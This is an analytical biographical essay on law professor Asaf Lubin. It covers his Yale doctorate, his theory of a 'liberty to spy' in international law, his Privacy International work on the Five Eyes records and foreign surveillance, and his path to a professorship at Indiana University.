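# Asaf Lubin's career in international law, from the Yale doctorate to Indiana University

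## Legal training, the Yale doctorate and the book on espionage law

Asaf Lubin is a law professor at Indiana University's Maurer School of Law. He writes on espionage, surveillance, cybersecurity and the military use of data and artificial intelligence. According to Indiana University Bloomington, he worked as an analyst in Israeli military intelligence from 2004 to 2009, took his first degrees at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 2014, and earned two graduate law degrees at Yale, in 2015 and 2020. He joined the Indiana faculty in 2020. His central claim is that a distinct body of law, which he calls the international law of intelligence, governs how states spy on one another in peacetime. Many international lawyers have held that no such law exists.

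### Early posts and degrees

In *Interview With Asaf Lubin*, an undated conversation from his time as a postdoctoral fellow at Tufts University, Lubin traces his interest in espionage law to the summer after high school, when he took an intelligence training course while many of his classmates went through boot camp for combat units. At weekends, the classmates told him about their discussions of what it means to take a life and when a soldier may open fire. Nobody on his own course raised the ethics of spying, the right to privacy or the legislation that applied to the trainees. He says he never felt he had done anything immoral or illegal in his years of service, and that he treated each assignment as a puzzle to solve. He began to examine that service only at law school, where he found that international lawyers had little to offer on it.

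Lubin's early legal work was closely tied to the Israeli state and the law of armed conflict. The dates here come from his curriculum vitae on the Indiana University Maurer School of Law website (2024). From 2011 to 2013 he was a research assistant to the Turkel commission, the public inquiry into the Israeli forces' boarding of a Gaza-bound flotilla on 31 May 2010. In 2012 he interned in the prosecutor's office of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. He then clerked in the legal adviser's office of Israel's foreign ministry in 2013 and 2014, and completed his combined degree in law and international relations in March 2014.

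At Yale, Lubin first took the LL.M. (Master of Laws), a one-year degree for people who already hold a law degree, and then the J.S.D. (Doctor of the Science of Law), Yale's research doctorate in law. W. Michael Reisman, who had co-written a long study of intelligence and world order in 1973, chaired his dissertation committee, and Lea Brilmayer and James J. Silk were its readers. During the doctorate, Lubin also spent a year as a Bernstein fellow at Privacy International and taught a seminar on espionage law to Yale undergraduates. His curriculum vitae dates the J.S.D. to May 2020, although he already speaks of having it in the Tufts interview.

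Lubin's dissertation appears under two titles. His curriculum vitae lists it as *The International Law of Intelligence: The World of Spycraft and the Law of Nations*, which is also the title of his later book. The abstract uses the title *The Law on Espionage*, with a subtitle about a move from agencies acting alone to multilateral mechanisms. He describes the project as an attempt to write the missing textbook on espionage.

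### The view he rejects

No general treaty regulates peacetime espionage, meaning one state's secret gathering of information about another outside armed conflict. The dispute over its legality is therefore mostly about customary international law, the rules that bind states because states follow them in practice and accept them as law. This acceptance, called *opinio juris*, is harder to prove than the practice when governments deny the activity.

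In *The Liberty to Spy* (2020), a *Harvard International Law Journal* article that sets out the first part of his doctoral argument, Lubin sorts earlier writers into three camps. Some followed Kant and thought spying unlawful because it destroys trust between nations. Others followed Hobbes, who held that a ruler who fails to spy neglects the people's safety. A third group placed espionage outside law altogether. Afsheen Radsan, a former CIA lawyer and the bluntest of this group, concluded in 2007 that international law does not change the reality of espionage and advised scholars to move on to other projects, which Lubin declined to do.

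A newer position, which is harder to dismiss, is best known from Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 expert restatement of the international law that applies to cyber operations. The experts held that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but that the method may. On this view there is no special law of spying, and lawyers check each operation against the ordinary rules on sovereignty, diplomatic relations and human rights. Lubin calls this the piecemeal approach. He agrees that spying is sometimes legal and sometimes not, but objects that the approach leaves unanswered when a state may decide to spy in the first place.

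### What a liberty to spy means

In his answer, Lubin borrows from Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who separated several relations that lawyers loosely call rights. If state A had a claim-right to spy on state B, B would owe A a duty not to interfere. If A has only a liberty, which Hohfeld also called a privilege, A owes B no duty to refrain, but B has no duty to let it spy. B may hunt A's agents, put them on trial, expel A's diplomats and pass laws against spying.

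Similarly, a runner in a race is at liberty to win, and the other runners are at liberty to stop her by running faster.

States can turn the liberty into a stronger right by agreement. In the two arms control treaties of 1972, SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", a euphemism for reconnaissance by satellite and similar devices. This gave each side a claim-right, limited to that kind of reconnaissance. Lubin credits the point to Simon Chesterman, who made it in a single paragraph in 2006. Lubin's own pieces from 2016 and 2019 had used "sovereign right" in their titles, so "liberty" is a more exact and more modest claim.

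To show that the liberty exists, Lubin looks for rules of international law that could not work unless states gathered intelligence. Self-defence is the clearest example. If a state may act against an imminent attack, as is widely held, it must know that the attack is imminent and know enough to keep its response necessary and proportionate. On a stricter view, the state must ask the UN Security Council for authority, but it still has to bring evidence, because the Council has no intelligence service of its own. Lubin concludes that a right to collect this information derives from the right of self-defence.

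He finds the same dependence elsewhere. The laws of war require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and armies compile much of that information before a war begins. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that complains of a breach must supply all possible evidence. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted that secret surveillance can be necessary in a democratic society. He also cites the right of states to survive. Jurists disagree about almost everything else concerning this right, but in his view they agree that states need to know what threatens them.

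The argument is weakest where it moves from a state's need for information to its freedom to take that information secretly. A rule that requires verification does not by itself permit every method of verification, and states also learn about one another through inspections, open sources and observation from outside the territory. The human rights cases concern a government's duties to individuals, which are separate from its duties to other governments.

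Lubin supports his argument with state practice as well as logic. In 2018 Israel displayed about 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs that its agents had stolen from Iran's nuclear archive. According to Lubin, Iran did not challenge the legality of the operation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency welcomed the chance to review the documents. The agency's response is the better evidence, because Iran had dismissed the presentation as a prearranged show and so had little reason to protest the theft.

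Lubin argues that the liberty to spy exists for certain purposes, so states can abuse it. This lets him set limits that the old idea that states may do whatever no rule forbids would not support. He accepts two purposes for peacetime espionage: protecting national security, and promoting international stability and cooperation. Relying on the general doctrine of abuse of rights, he concludes that a state may not spy to advance personal interests, to commit an internationally wrongful act, to advance corporate interests or to exploit post-colonial relations.

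### Three stages, applied to the CIA's vaccination scheme

The liberty belongs to the first part of a framework modelled on the law of war, which treats the decision to fight, the conduct of the fighting and its aftermath separately. Lubin calls the parts *jus ad explorationem* (the decision to spy), *jus in exploratione* (the choice of means and targets) and *jus post explorationem* (what follows an operation). Critics of the analogy, including Raphael Bitton, object that war interrupts a peace whereas intelligence work never stops. Lubin answers that agencies run separate operations, with code names and mission statements, and that a lawyer can review these operations one at a time.

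In the Tufts interview, Lubin raises a case that tests all three parts. *The Guardian* reported in July 2011 that the CIA had organised a fake vaccination programme to obtain DNA from Osama bin Laden's family in the Pakistani town where it believed he was hiding. The agency recruited a senior Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to help give hepatitis B injections. Lubin asks what law applies at each stage but gives no verdict, so the conclusions in the next four paragraphs apply his criteria but are not his own.

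Lubin's definition of an intelligence operation covers the "passive gathering" of information and excludes covert action. A staged public health campaign is hard to describe as "passive", and if it counts as covert action, the framework does not apply to it.

If the vaccination scheme counts as intelligence gathering, the decision to spy looks lawful, since finding the leader of al-Qaeda served national security. But US forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, and if that raid was unlawful, the scheme may have been spying as a means to a wrongful act, the second of Lubin's four abuses.

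The means are much harder to defend. Lubin tests them against six general principles: rule of law, good faith, proportionality, effectiveness, fairness and comity (the consideration that states owe one another). The CIA exploited patients' trust in a doctor. The harm also spread well beyond the target, because people in the tribal areas near the Afghan border came to see vaccinators as potential spies. A lawyer could reasonably find the purpose lawful and the method unlawful. But the principles have no fixed weights, and another lawyer might think that such an important target justified the deception.

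After the exposure, the CIA publicly promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again. This fits Lubin's account of the third stage, in which scandals help to produce rules that governments would never negotiate openly. He returned to this idea in a 2020 essay on the SolarWinds hack. One agency's promise is far from a custom among states, however. The third stage also includes accountability, through diplomacy and oversight bodies as well as formal state responsibility and criminal liability. Pakistan was never obliged to tolerate the scheme, because a liberty to spy imposes no duty on the state that is spied upon.

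### The objection from sovereignty

The strongest argument against Lubin's position rests on territorial sovereignty. A state has exclusive authority over its own territory, so another state's agent who enters secretly to gather information, for whatever purpose, exercises foreign power there without consent. Most of the Tallinn experts took this view of an agent who physically enters another country and loads spyware from a USB drive. They knew that such spying is common but observed that states have not defended it as lawful. Russell Buchan, a British scholar of cyber espionage, goes further, arguing that hacking from abroad into computers on a state's territory also breaches its sovereignty, even if it causes no damage. He and Iñaki Navarrete have argued that no customary exception can have formed, because custom develops through public claims and responses, and states caught spying deny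 it.

Lubin disputes the premise about secrecy. States hide the details of their operations, but everyone knows that they spy, and he thinks such "shallow" secrets can shape custom. He draws on his supervisor's distinction between a "myth system", the rules elites profess, and an "operational code", the rules they apply. He argues that people who cite sovereignty against a practice that nearly every government maintains mistake the myth system for the operational code, and alienate the intelligence officers whom the law is supposed to guide.

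He has two further objections to drawing the line at the border. A rule that permits remote interception but forbids human agents favours rich states with satellites and access to cables, and outlaws the cheaper methods open to poor ones. Territory is also a poor guide to digital operations, where an agent in one country may steal files in a second through servers in three more. These are good reasons to want a different rule, but they do not show that states have already accepted one.

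Lubin's best argument that states accept a liberty to spy comes from their protests against spying. In 2013 Chancellor Angela Merkel condemned American surveillance of her communications, and Germany later expelled a senior US official. Two years after the scandal broke, reports emerged that Germany's foreign intelligence service had spied on European ministries and institutions at the request of the US National Security Agency. Lubin thinks states are behaving as holders of a liberty would, each spying and resisting being spied upon, though others see hypocrisy.

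The reading is ingenious, but it explains some protests better than others. Expelling an official is compatible with a liberty to spy, but accusing another state of illegality is not. Lubin gives an example of such an accusation in his own interview. When an Iranian surveillance drone entered Israeli airspace, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had "brazenly violated Israel's sovereignty", although Israel had flown surveillance aircraft over Syria and Lebanon for decades. Either Netanyahu was reciting the myth system or governments do regard some territorial spying as a legal wrong. A 1991 German federal court decision, which Lubin counts as permissive, also supports him less than it seems to. The court said that peacetime espionage was not unlawful, but it found no usage sufficient to establish a custom "permitting, prohibiting or otherwise regulating" it. The liberty is therefore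 more convincing as a description of how states behave than as proof of what they have accepted as law.

### From the dissertation to the book

*The Liberty to Spy* won Yale's Ambrose Gherini Prize for the best paper in international law in 2020. In an interview on 2 March 2024, published as JURIST's *International Law Expert Asaf Lubin on the Convergence of International Law* (2024), Lubin said he expected his book on espionage law late in the autumn. His curriculum vitae, dated two days later, had Oxford University Press releasing it that summer. The book missed both dates, and Georgetown Law's *The International Law of Intelligence* (2025), the notice for a talk in September 2025, gave the publication year as 2026. Harvard Law School's *Book Talk* (2026) still listed the book as forthcoming for an event on 9 February.

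Three days later he spoke at Columbia. The notice for that talk, Columbia Law School's *Intelligence and International Law* (2026), calls him the book's author and gives the book's date only as 2026. An undated biography, Just Security's *Asaf Lubin*, lists the book without the word "forthcoming". The biography is probably later than the Harvard notice, because it lists him as a full professor and the notice listed him as an associate professor. The evidence suggests that the book was published in 2026, after the February talks, but doesn't establish the exact day.

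The book keeps the dissertation's main thesis but supports it differently. In the article, Lubin derived the liberty to spy largely from rules made for other purposes, such as self-defence. In the interview with JURIST, he describes the book as a case against relying on general international law, meaning the rules on sovereignty, non-intervention, human rights, diplomacy and the sea. He says that nobody wrote those rules with spying in mind and that they give little help in regulating the choice of means, targets and campaigns. He proposes specialised rules drawn from intelligence ethics and the history of intelligence as a craft.

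Columbia Law School describes the book as a study of how states authorise, conduct, contest and absorb intelligence operations and spy scandals. Lubin uses that record to reconstruct a legal order suited to rivals who know different things and can plausibly deny what they do. This broader history could supply the evidence the article lacked that states and their agencies treat certain limits as binding. The main test for the book is whether it does. Lubin did not fully commit himself on this point in 2024, when he told JURIST that his rules exist as customary law "or at least could exist", as proposals for what the law should become.

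Lubin also wants law schools to teach espionage law. Harvard Gazette's *Even war has rules, so why none for espionage?* (2023) reports a talk in which he complained that courses include sessions on the law of the sea and of outer space but none on intelligence. He cited the laws of war as a precedent for those who think spying can't be regulated. People once thought war was beyond the law too, he argued, but it now has a legal framework, however unhappy one may be with the rules.

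Little reaction to the book itself has been published so far, and the clearest sign of how the field has received its argument is Lubin's ties to other scholars. He praised Buchan's 2019 study as a valuable contribution to an emerging debate, in a comment reproduced on The Portobello Bookshop's *Cyber Espionage and International Law* page. The two later wrote a survey chapter, *Intelligence and international law* (Lubin and Buchan, 2026), for the second edition of an Oxford handbook on intelligence. Navarrete moderated the Harvard book talk. The branch-by-branch method that Lubin criticises is still in use. IndiePubs' *Cyber espionage in international law* (2026) advertises a Manchester University Press volume, dated June 2026, that takes its examples from sovereignty, diplomacy, human rights and economic law.

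## The Privacy International fellowship and his work on surveillance

Lubin spent a year of his doctorate at Privacy International, a London-based organisation that works for stronger privacy protection and against illegal surveillance. His curriculum vitae on the Indiana University Maurer School of Law website lists him as a Robert L. Bernstein International Human Rights Fellow on the organisation's legal team in 2016 and 2017. The Bernstein fellowship pays for Yale law graduates to spend a year in human rights work.

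Few details of his casework at Privacy International are public. The Leitner Center, a human rights centre at Fordham Law School in New York, advertised a lunch talk by him on the international right to privacy, and he began to write about new surveillance laws in Europe. A biographical note from the University of Michigan Law School, written during the fellowship, lists both his years as an Israeli intelligence analyst and his year at Privacy International as experience that his research draws on, with no sign that he had changed his views. His articles from the period are consistent with this. In them he defends the right to privacy against people who deny that foreigners have it, and intelligence agencies against people who want identical rules at home and abroad.

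### The Five Eyes records

Five Eyes is the signals intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members intercept communications and by default share what they collect, along with their methods. The alliance is based on a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States, later called the UKUSA Agreement. As of 2017, the most recent public version dated from the mid-1950s.

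In July 2017, Privacy International and Yale Law School's Media Freedom and Information Access Clinic sued the National Security Agency (NSA) and three other US government bodies for records about the Five Eyes alliance. They sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. Lubin's documented contribution is an article on the first documents released, written with Scarlet Kim, Diana Lee and Paulina Perlin. The website Lawfare published it in April 2018, and Privacy International also published it as *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018).

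The releases included UKUSA appendices running to 1961 and a 1961 General Security Agreement on how Britain and the United States handle each other's secrets. They also included a 1998 extension of the agreement on Pine Gap, a base in central Australia from which the United States controls surveillance satellites. They did not include the current UKUSA text.

The four authors complained first about unpublished agreements. US law requires the State Department to publish the country's international agreements, unless the president thinks disclosure would harm national security. The department had published the Pine Gap extension but not the 1966 agreement that contains the terms, although Australia had published it. Neither government appeared to have published the General Security Agreement. The authors thought national security was a poor excuse, since Australia had already published one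 text and the department had just released the other. A better excuse is that officials in the 1960s may not have regarded these documents as binding international agreements, a category nobody had yet defined. But both agreements still seem to be in force, and the authors concluded that the department should have published them.

The General Security Agreement also has an annex on private contractors. Classified material normally passes from one government to the other, but the annex allowed the United States to send it directly to a cleared British-owned firm on American soil, and Britain to do the same with a cleared American-owned firm. Most accounts of early intelligence contracting describe technical work, such as building spy planes and computers. The annex is not limited to technical work, and it sets no criteria for which intelligence tasks a government may give to a company. It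 is evidence of what the two governments allowed, but it does not establish what contractors received.

The most useful find was the wording of the "third party rule", which stops a state from passing on intelligence without the consent of the state that supplied it. Outsiders rarely see the rule in writing, but the 1961 papers contain two versions, and both forbid release to a "third Government". Governments have nevertheless applied the rule to their own oversight bodies, so a watchdog may need a foreign agency's permission to see what that agency shared with the watchdog's own country. The 1961 wording barely supports that reading, since a domestic watchdog is not a third government. The authors suggested a clause that would expressly let oversight bodies in both countries review shared material.

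They accepted that the rule can also protect people from misuse of shared information. Their example was Maher Arar. After receiving inaccurate intelligence from Canada, the United States detained him and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. The example is imperfect, because Canada gave the intelligence to the United States itself, and a ban on passing it to others would not have prevented the detention.

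Records the NSA released in September 2018 suggest that publication is a smaller part of the problem than it had seemed. *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) describes a 1985 review of the NSA's relationship with GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The reviewer wrote that the main agreement was so general that it had needed almost no changes, and that much of the division of labour had grown out of personal contact, with no formal document. In 1993, NSA staff proposed listing what the agency did not share with Britain, because listing what it did share would take too many working hours.

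Other documents show how closely the NSA and GCHQ work together. A 1997 briefing for President Clinton mentions parts of GCHQ, with the key word blacked out, that "exist solely to satisfy NSA tasking". In an undated assessment, an NSA liaison officer complained that British staff working inside the NSA had begun to lobby for GCHQ. Kim and Perlin also report that a directive revised in 2015 covers partners' access to NSA data sets, which it defines to include material that nobody has yet screened to protect Americans' identities. Even if the governments published every formal agreement, outsiders would not know what the partners exchange.

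### Where the right to privacy comes from

In 2017, Lubin argued with Frédéric Sourgens, a law professor at Washburn University in Kansas, about whether a foreigner has any legal right against such interception. The two knew each other from the 2016 Jessup moot court competition, for which Lubin had written the problem.

The usual starting point is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a widely accepted UN treaty that forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. In *The Privacy Principle* (2017), Sourgens found it inadequate because the United States maintains that it applies only on a state's own territory, China has not ratified it, and governments can suspend the right in an emergency. He thought customary law was little better, because states tend to favour surveillance in practice. He proposed relying on "general principles of law", a source of international law that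 jurists can derive by comparing national legal systems. He compared the private law of the United States, France, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and found enough agreement to support a general privacy principle.

Lubin (2017), in *A Principled Defence of the International Human Right to Privacy*, replied to Sourgens that privacy is not a general principle of law. General principles, such as good faith, are ideas that a legal system cannot do without, and Lubin thought privacy too contested and too easily limited to be one. He also found the argument circular, since Sourgens set the treaty right aside as inadequate and then used it to show that his principle fitted international law. Lubin added that the new principle would have no better means of enforcement than the treaty right, and that people who relied on it would lose access to the human rights courts and committees.

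Lubin's most damaging objection was that Sourgens had looked only at private law and left out the exemptions for the state. Israel's privacy statute makes an infringement of privacy a civil wrong, but it exempts the police, military intelligence and the security services when they act reasonably in the course of their duties. According to Lubin, none of the statutes protects a foreigner abroad.

Lubin preferred to defend the existing right. Agencies store, search and analyse intercepted messages at home, under their own government's control, so in his view the covenant applies even when the person concerned is in another country. This argument is good but not settled. The covenant protects people within a state's territory "and" subject to its jurisdiction, and, as explained in a post on Lawfare, how far it applies abroad depends partly on how one reads that "and".

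Lubin's argument is less convincing for states outside the covenant, where he relied on custom. He supported the customary right mainly with a passage from one book, and he did not overcome Sourgens's point about what states actually do. The security exemptions he used against the privacy principle also weaken the case for a custom that restrains foreign surveillance.

### Weaker protection for foreigners

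In *We Only Spy on Foreigners*, Lubin (2018) argued that some of the difference in privacy between foreigners and people at home is justified, even if foreigners have a right to privacy. The article won Yale's Raphael Lemkin Prize for the best paper in human rights law.

His main example of the practice is France, which passed separate laws on domestic and international surveillance in 2015. French agencies could keep the content of domestic communications for up to thirty days and that of foreign ones for up to twelve months. They could keep metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, for up to four years if it was domestic and six if it was foreign. The government had to consult an independent commission before spying on a judge, lawyer, journalist or member of parliament inside France, but not before spying on their counterparts abroad. Israel and Egypt went further, regulating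 only domestic surveillance by statute and leaving foreign surveillance to secret orders.

In a 2015 survey for Amnesty International of about 15,000 people in thirteen countries, 45 per cent favoured their government monitoring foreign nationals, and 26 per cent favoured it monitoring citizens. In the United States the figures were 50 and 20 per cent.

When Lubin calls the universal right to privacy a myth in this setting, he is using the distinction between a "myth system" and an "operational code" that he also applied to espionage. A myth system expresses values that people sincerely hold and that can still influence decisions, so he is not calling the right false. UN officials uphold equal privacy for everyone, and in 2014 Ben Emmerson, the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, called unequal regimes "a clear violation" of the covenant. Agencies work under an operational code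 that separates "our" privacy from "theirs", and Lubin wants to bring that code closer to the myth.

Under human rights law, unequal treatment is discrimination only if it lacks a reasonable and objective justification. Lubin rejects several proposed justifications. He argues that home-grown terrorism shows foreigners are not inherently more dangerous than citizens. The law professor Orin Kerr argued that governments owe rights to the people whose consent makes those governments legitimate, but Lubin objects that this would end human rights duties abroad altogether. A Just Security post replies to this kind of argument that the covenant is also a compact, which the United States has entered, and that it guarantees privacy to all human beings. Eric Posner, another law professor, compared an analyst who reads a stranger's email to a policeman who overhears a conversation on a bus. Lubin answered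 that mass surveillance is like putting an officer on every bus in a foreign country.

He offers three justifications of his own. First, authorities at home can demand records, question witnesses and arrest suspects, so they have less need to intercept messages. They have no such powers abroad, a contrast the British government illustrated with a suspect in Birmingham and another in Cairo. Second, foreign interception is technically harder and takes years to prepare, so agencies cannot switch it on for each warrant. Third, people usually have more to fear from the government of the place where they live, because it can detain or deport them.

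The argument from legal powers is the most persuasive, but it may not be enough to support Lubin's conclusion. Courts already ask whether surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and a judge could consider the lack of alternatives in Cairo without a separate set of rules. The technical argument is weak for the United States and Germany, since Lubin acknowledges that much of the world's internet traffic passes through their territory. On harm, he concedes that people travel and that agencies share what they collect. This is a large concession in light of the Five Eyes records, because when partners exchange intercepts by default, a foreign agency's files can reach the target's own government.

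### The standard he proposes

Lubin's standard has eight parts, most of which would make existing law stricter. The distinction between domestic and foreign surveillance must depend on where the target is, never on nationality, so a foreigner living in France would have the same protection as a French citizen there. Agencies must treat every communication as domestic until they can show otherwise. An email with only one end in the country counts as domestic, though many surveillance laws treat it as foreign. Embassies, registered ships and aircraft, overseas detention centres and occupied territory also count as domestic.

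Parliaments must regulate foreign surveillance by public statute, and Lubin suggests they might have to translate the law for the people it affects. He wants the same bodies to oversee foreign and domestic surveillance, and more disclosure about "selectors", the search terms agencies use to pick out messages. States might also have less freedom over how they notify and compensate foreigners. Tighter rules on intelligence sharing would stop an agency from obtaining through a partner what it could not lawfully collect itself.

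The standard is looser in two places. The European Court of Human Rights requires surveillance laws to specify the offences that justify interception, the people whose communications may be intercepted, how long interception may last, how the data is handled, the precautions for sharing it and the rules for erasing it. Lubin would keep all six requirements but let details such as storage periods differ for foreign surveillance. He would also allow temporary "bulk warrants", which cover a broad set of cables and targets, while an agency tests where the relevant messages travel. The agency would then have to stop the wider collection and discard what it did not need.

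Lubin insists that this exception does not legalise mass surveillance, but it could still become very broad. The British government told the court that internet messages take whatever route is most efficient, depending on cost and traffic. If the routes keep changing, an agency can plausibly say that it is always testing.

### The objection about location

Critics reply that a human right cannot depend on a person's nationality or location. Douwe Korff, who advised a German parliamentary inquiry into Five Eyes surveillance in 2014, argued that neither foreign nationality nor interception abroad justifies weaker protection. Lubin agrees about nationality but thinks interception abroad can justify weaker protection.

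Ten human rights organisations, including Privacy International, argued in a case against Britain at the European Court of Human Rights that its surveillance rules were discriminatory. They objected that GCHQ needed a certificate to target someone in Britain but not the same person on holiday abroad, and to target a campaign group's London office but not its German one. Lubin thought it was rational to distinguish by location and urged the court to reject the discrimination claim. His article publicly opposed his host organisation's argument, and he noted that the views in it were his own.

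He does not hold this position consistently, however. He would treat the German office like the London one if the group was registered and mainly active in Britain, unless the government could justify treating them differently. He also says agencies should not escape the domestic rules just because a citizen has travelled abroad. These exceptions depend on ties to the state, which reintroduces a criterion close to nationality.

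The disagreement is also about tactics. Lubin thinks that campaigners who insist on full equality are failing in their larger aim, because foreigners get almost no protection in practice, and that accepting some differences would bring the agencies back to negotiations. He gives no evidence that any agency would accept his conditions in return.

Arguing against Sourgens, Lubin credited activists with changing how intelligence agencies work. But two of the successes he cited, a US ruling against the bulk collection of telephone records and Canada's temporary halt to some intelligence sharing, mainly protected Americans and Canadians from their own governments. They support his complaint that foreigners have gained little, but give no reason to think that foreigners would gain more if campaigners asked for less.

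## Research affiliations and the Indiana professorship

Lubin was still working on his doctorate when he left Privacy International in 2017, and he became a professor in the United States three years later. His route was unusual because he has no J.D., the three-year degree that American lawyers usually take before they qualify and that most American law professors hold. His first law degree is Israeli, and the two graduate law degrees he took at Yale mainly attract lawyers from abroad.

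In 2020, the year he started at Indiana, Lubin wrote a "survival guide" to the U.S. law teaching market for students who had first trained in law outside the United States. It appeared on PrawfsBlawg, a blog run by law professors. *Field Notes from the U.S. Law Teaching Market* (Blaszczyk, 2026) describes this market as highly competitive, with unwritten norms and a traditional reliance on particular institutional signals.

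Most American law schools expect professors to split their time about equally between teaching and scholarship, and they hire and grant tenure on both, according to Georgetown Law's *Introduction to the Legal Academy* (2020). Columbia Law School's *Do I want to be a law professor?* advises that scholarly promise is increasingly not enough, and that applicants should have at least one polished paper to present. By the autumn of 2020 Lubin had several, including his prize-winning articles on foreign surveillance and the liberty to spy. He had also taught an undergraduate seminar on espionage at Yale College in the autumns of 2017 and 2018. This record probably made up for his lack of a J.D., although a Yale doctorate is itself a strong credential.

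### Fellowships and affiliations

Lubin took up three research affiliations before his Indiana professorship. According to his curriculum vitae at Indiana University Maurer School of Law, in the autumn of 2016 he joined the Information Society Project, a Yale Law School centre that studies law and information technology, as a resident fellow, and he later became an affiliated fellow. In 2018 he became a visiting scholar at the Hebrew University's Federmann centre, which researches cybersecurity, including its legal side. In 2019 he joined Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and its effects on society, first as an affiliate and then as a faculty associate.

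An affiliation gives a scholar a title, a group of colleagues and a place to present work. It usually comes without a salary or regular teaching, and it does not lead to tenure, an appointment that a university can end only on limited grounds. Scholars can therefore hold several at once alongside a job elsewhere, as Lubin has done since 2018.

In 2018 and 2019, Lubin was a postdoctoral fellow in cybersecurity policy at Tufts University's Fletcher School. He and Susan Landau, a cybersecurity scholar at Tufts, wrote an article on whether Congress should extend the telephone-records programme it had set up under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. He also contributed to United Nations teaching materials on cybercrime.

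Lubin's interests widened in these years from spying to the private law of cyberattacks, especially insurance. The Berkman Klein Center lists a 2019 paper in which he argued for limited legal intervention in the kinds of cyber harm that insurers may cover. Insurance can create a policy problem by changing behaviour. If insurers repay ransoms, victims may pay more readily and criminals may attack more often. That year he also commented for Bloomberg Law on whether an insurer could refuse to pay for an attack linked to a foreign state. The question involves both of his subjects, because many policies exclude acts of war, and someone must decide whether a state was behind the attack and whether it amounted to war.

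His newer work also made him easier for law schools to hire. Few need a full-time specialist in espionage, but all teach torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Torts became one of his main courses at Indiana.

### The Indiana post and his present rank

Lubin joined the Maurer School of Law as an associate professor in the autumn of 2020. He sat on its admissions committee in his first year, its faculty recruitment committee in his second, and its dean search committee in 2022. He has also served on the committees of two doctoral students and become a fellow of Indiana's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research.

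Lubin did not have tenure when he arrived at Indiana University. The university's *Faculty Tenure and Promotion* policy (1968, last reviewed June 2026) covers assistant, associate and full professors, whether tenured or working towards tenure. Boyd reported in *Lubin earns Indiana University’s Outstanding Junior Faculty Award* (April 2025) that Lubin was one of six Bloomington professors to receive the award, the most prestigious campus-level prize reserved for faculty without tenure.

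Lubin does not appear in the Bloomington lists in Indiana University's *Promotion & Tenure Report* (2025), which the trustees approved that June. In January 2026 the university's Hamilton Lugar School, where he is affiliated faculty, still listed him as an associate professor. By July, Just Security was calling him Professor of Law.

The most likely date for the promotion is 1 July 2026. Indiana University School of Education's *Faculty earn promotions and tenure* (2026) announced promotions that the trustees approved in June and that took effect on that day, and the law school probably followed the same calendar. Lawfare still described him as an associate professor in November, most likely because nobody had updated the entry, so the evidence for his full professorship is the Just Security biography.

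### Teaching at Indiana and Columbia

Besides torts, Lubin has taught cybersecurity law, international law and, in the spring of 2024, a course on espionage. In February 2022 he was one of five teachers at the school to receive a Trustees' Teaching Award. According to Indiana University Maurer School of Law's *Changing the landscape of admissions*, he had been the first instructor for many of the second-year students, in a torts course compressed into four weeks by the pandemic timetable. The student committee praised his clear answers in and out of class and the effort he put into exam preparation. Students also rated his teaching of advanced courses highly.

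In the autumn of 2023, Lubin visited Columbia Law School, where he taught a weekly seminar called Intelligence and International Law with Matthew Waxman, a Columbia professor who works on national security law. The syllabus opens with Simon Chesterman's remark that intelligence exists in a "legal penumbra", which the course aimed to test. Students needed a previous course in international law, and they wrote four response papers and a research paper.

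The first class was about how to define an intelligence operation, since customary law has no accepted definition of espionage. The second covered the *Lotus* case of 1927, which lawyers cite for the idea that states may do whatever no rule forbids. The syllabus contrasts this idea with the public rules on territory and diplomacy, and covers the search for an alternative to both.

One of the suggested cases, Timor-Leste's dispute with Australia, is a good test of Lubin's own theory. Timor-Leste accused Australia of bugging its government during negotiations over a treaty on the oil and gas beneath the Timor Sea. It later took Australia to the International Court of Justice for seizing documents from one of Timor-Leste's lawyers, and the court ordered interim measures in March 2014. In *The Liberty to Spy*, Lubin excludes spying that advances corporate interests or exploits post-colonial relations.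 If the aim was a better share of the gas for Australian companies, the bugging falls outside the liberty he defends, even though Australia could say it had a national interest in the negotiations.

The third class divided the scholarship into finer categories than his article had. For writers who think spying is sometimes lawful, the syllabus lists the piecemeal approach and two others. Pragmatists expect the real limits on spying to come from inside the intelligence world, through agencies' own rules, pressure from partner agencies and administrative procedures. The students read articles by Ashley Deeks, an American law professor who has written about this peer pressure. The other group would regulate intelligence directly by ethical standards, some adapted from just war theory. Lubin's book is closest to this last group, but it also needs the pragmatists' evidence, because agencies' habits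 can support a claim about custom only if they exist.

The course centered on a gap that Lubin believes his own work fills, which could have biased the discussion. The required reading limited that risk by including Radsan, who thought the legal question hopeless, and Buchan, who thinks the ordinary rules already answer much of it. A chapter of Lubin's unpublished book was only suggested reading.

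### Who answers for faulty intelligence

The seminar also covered the use of intelligence in choosing military targets, the subject of Lubin's best-known article from his Indiana years, *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (*Yale Journal of International Law*, 2022). The article concerns the care an agency owes when others will use the information it gathers to decide whom to attack, whereas *The Liberty to Spy* defended states' freedom to gather information.

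Lubin argues that the laws of war do not regulate how agencies produce, verify and pass on intelligence in wartime, which creates an accountability gap when faulty intelligence leads to a strike on the wrong target.

The gap comes partly from the wording of the rules. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the conduct of hostilities, places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An analyst who supplies a building's coordinates may do neither. The commander decides, but lawyers generally judge commanders by the information reasonably available at the time. If the file looked sound, the commander may have acted lawfully even though the target was a hospital.

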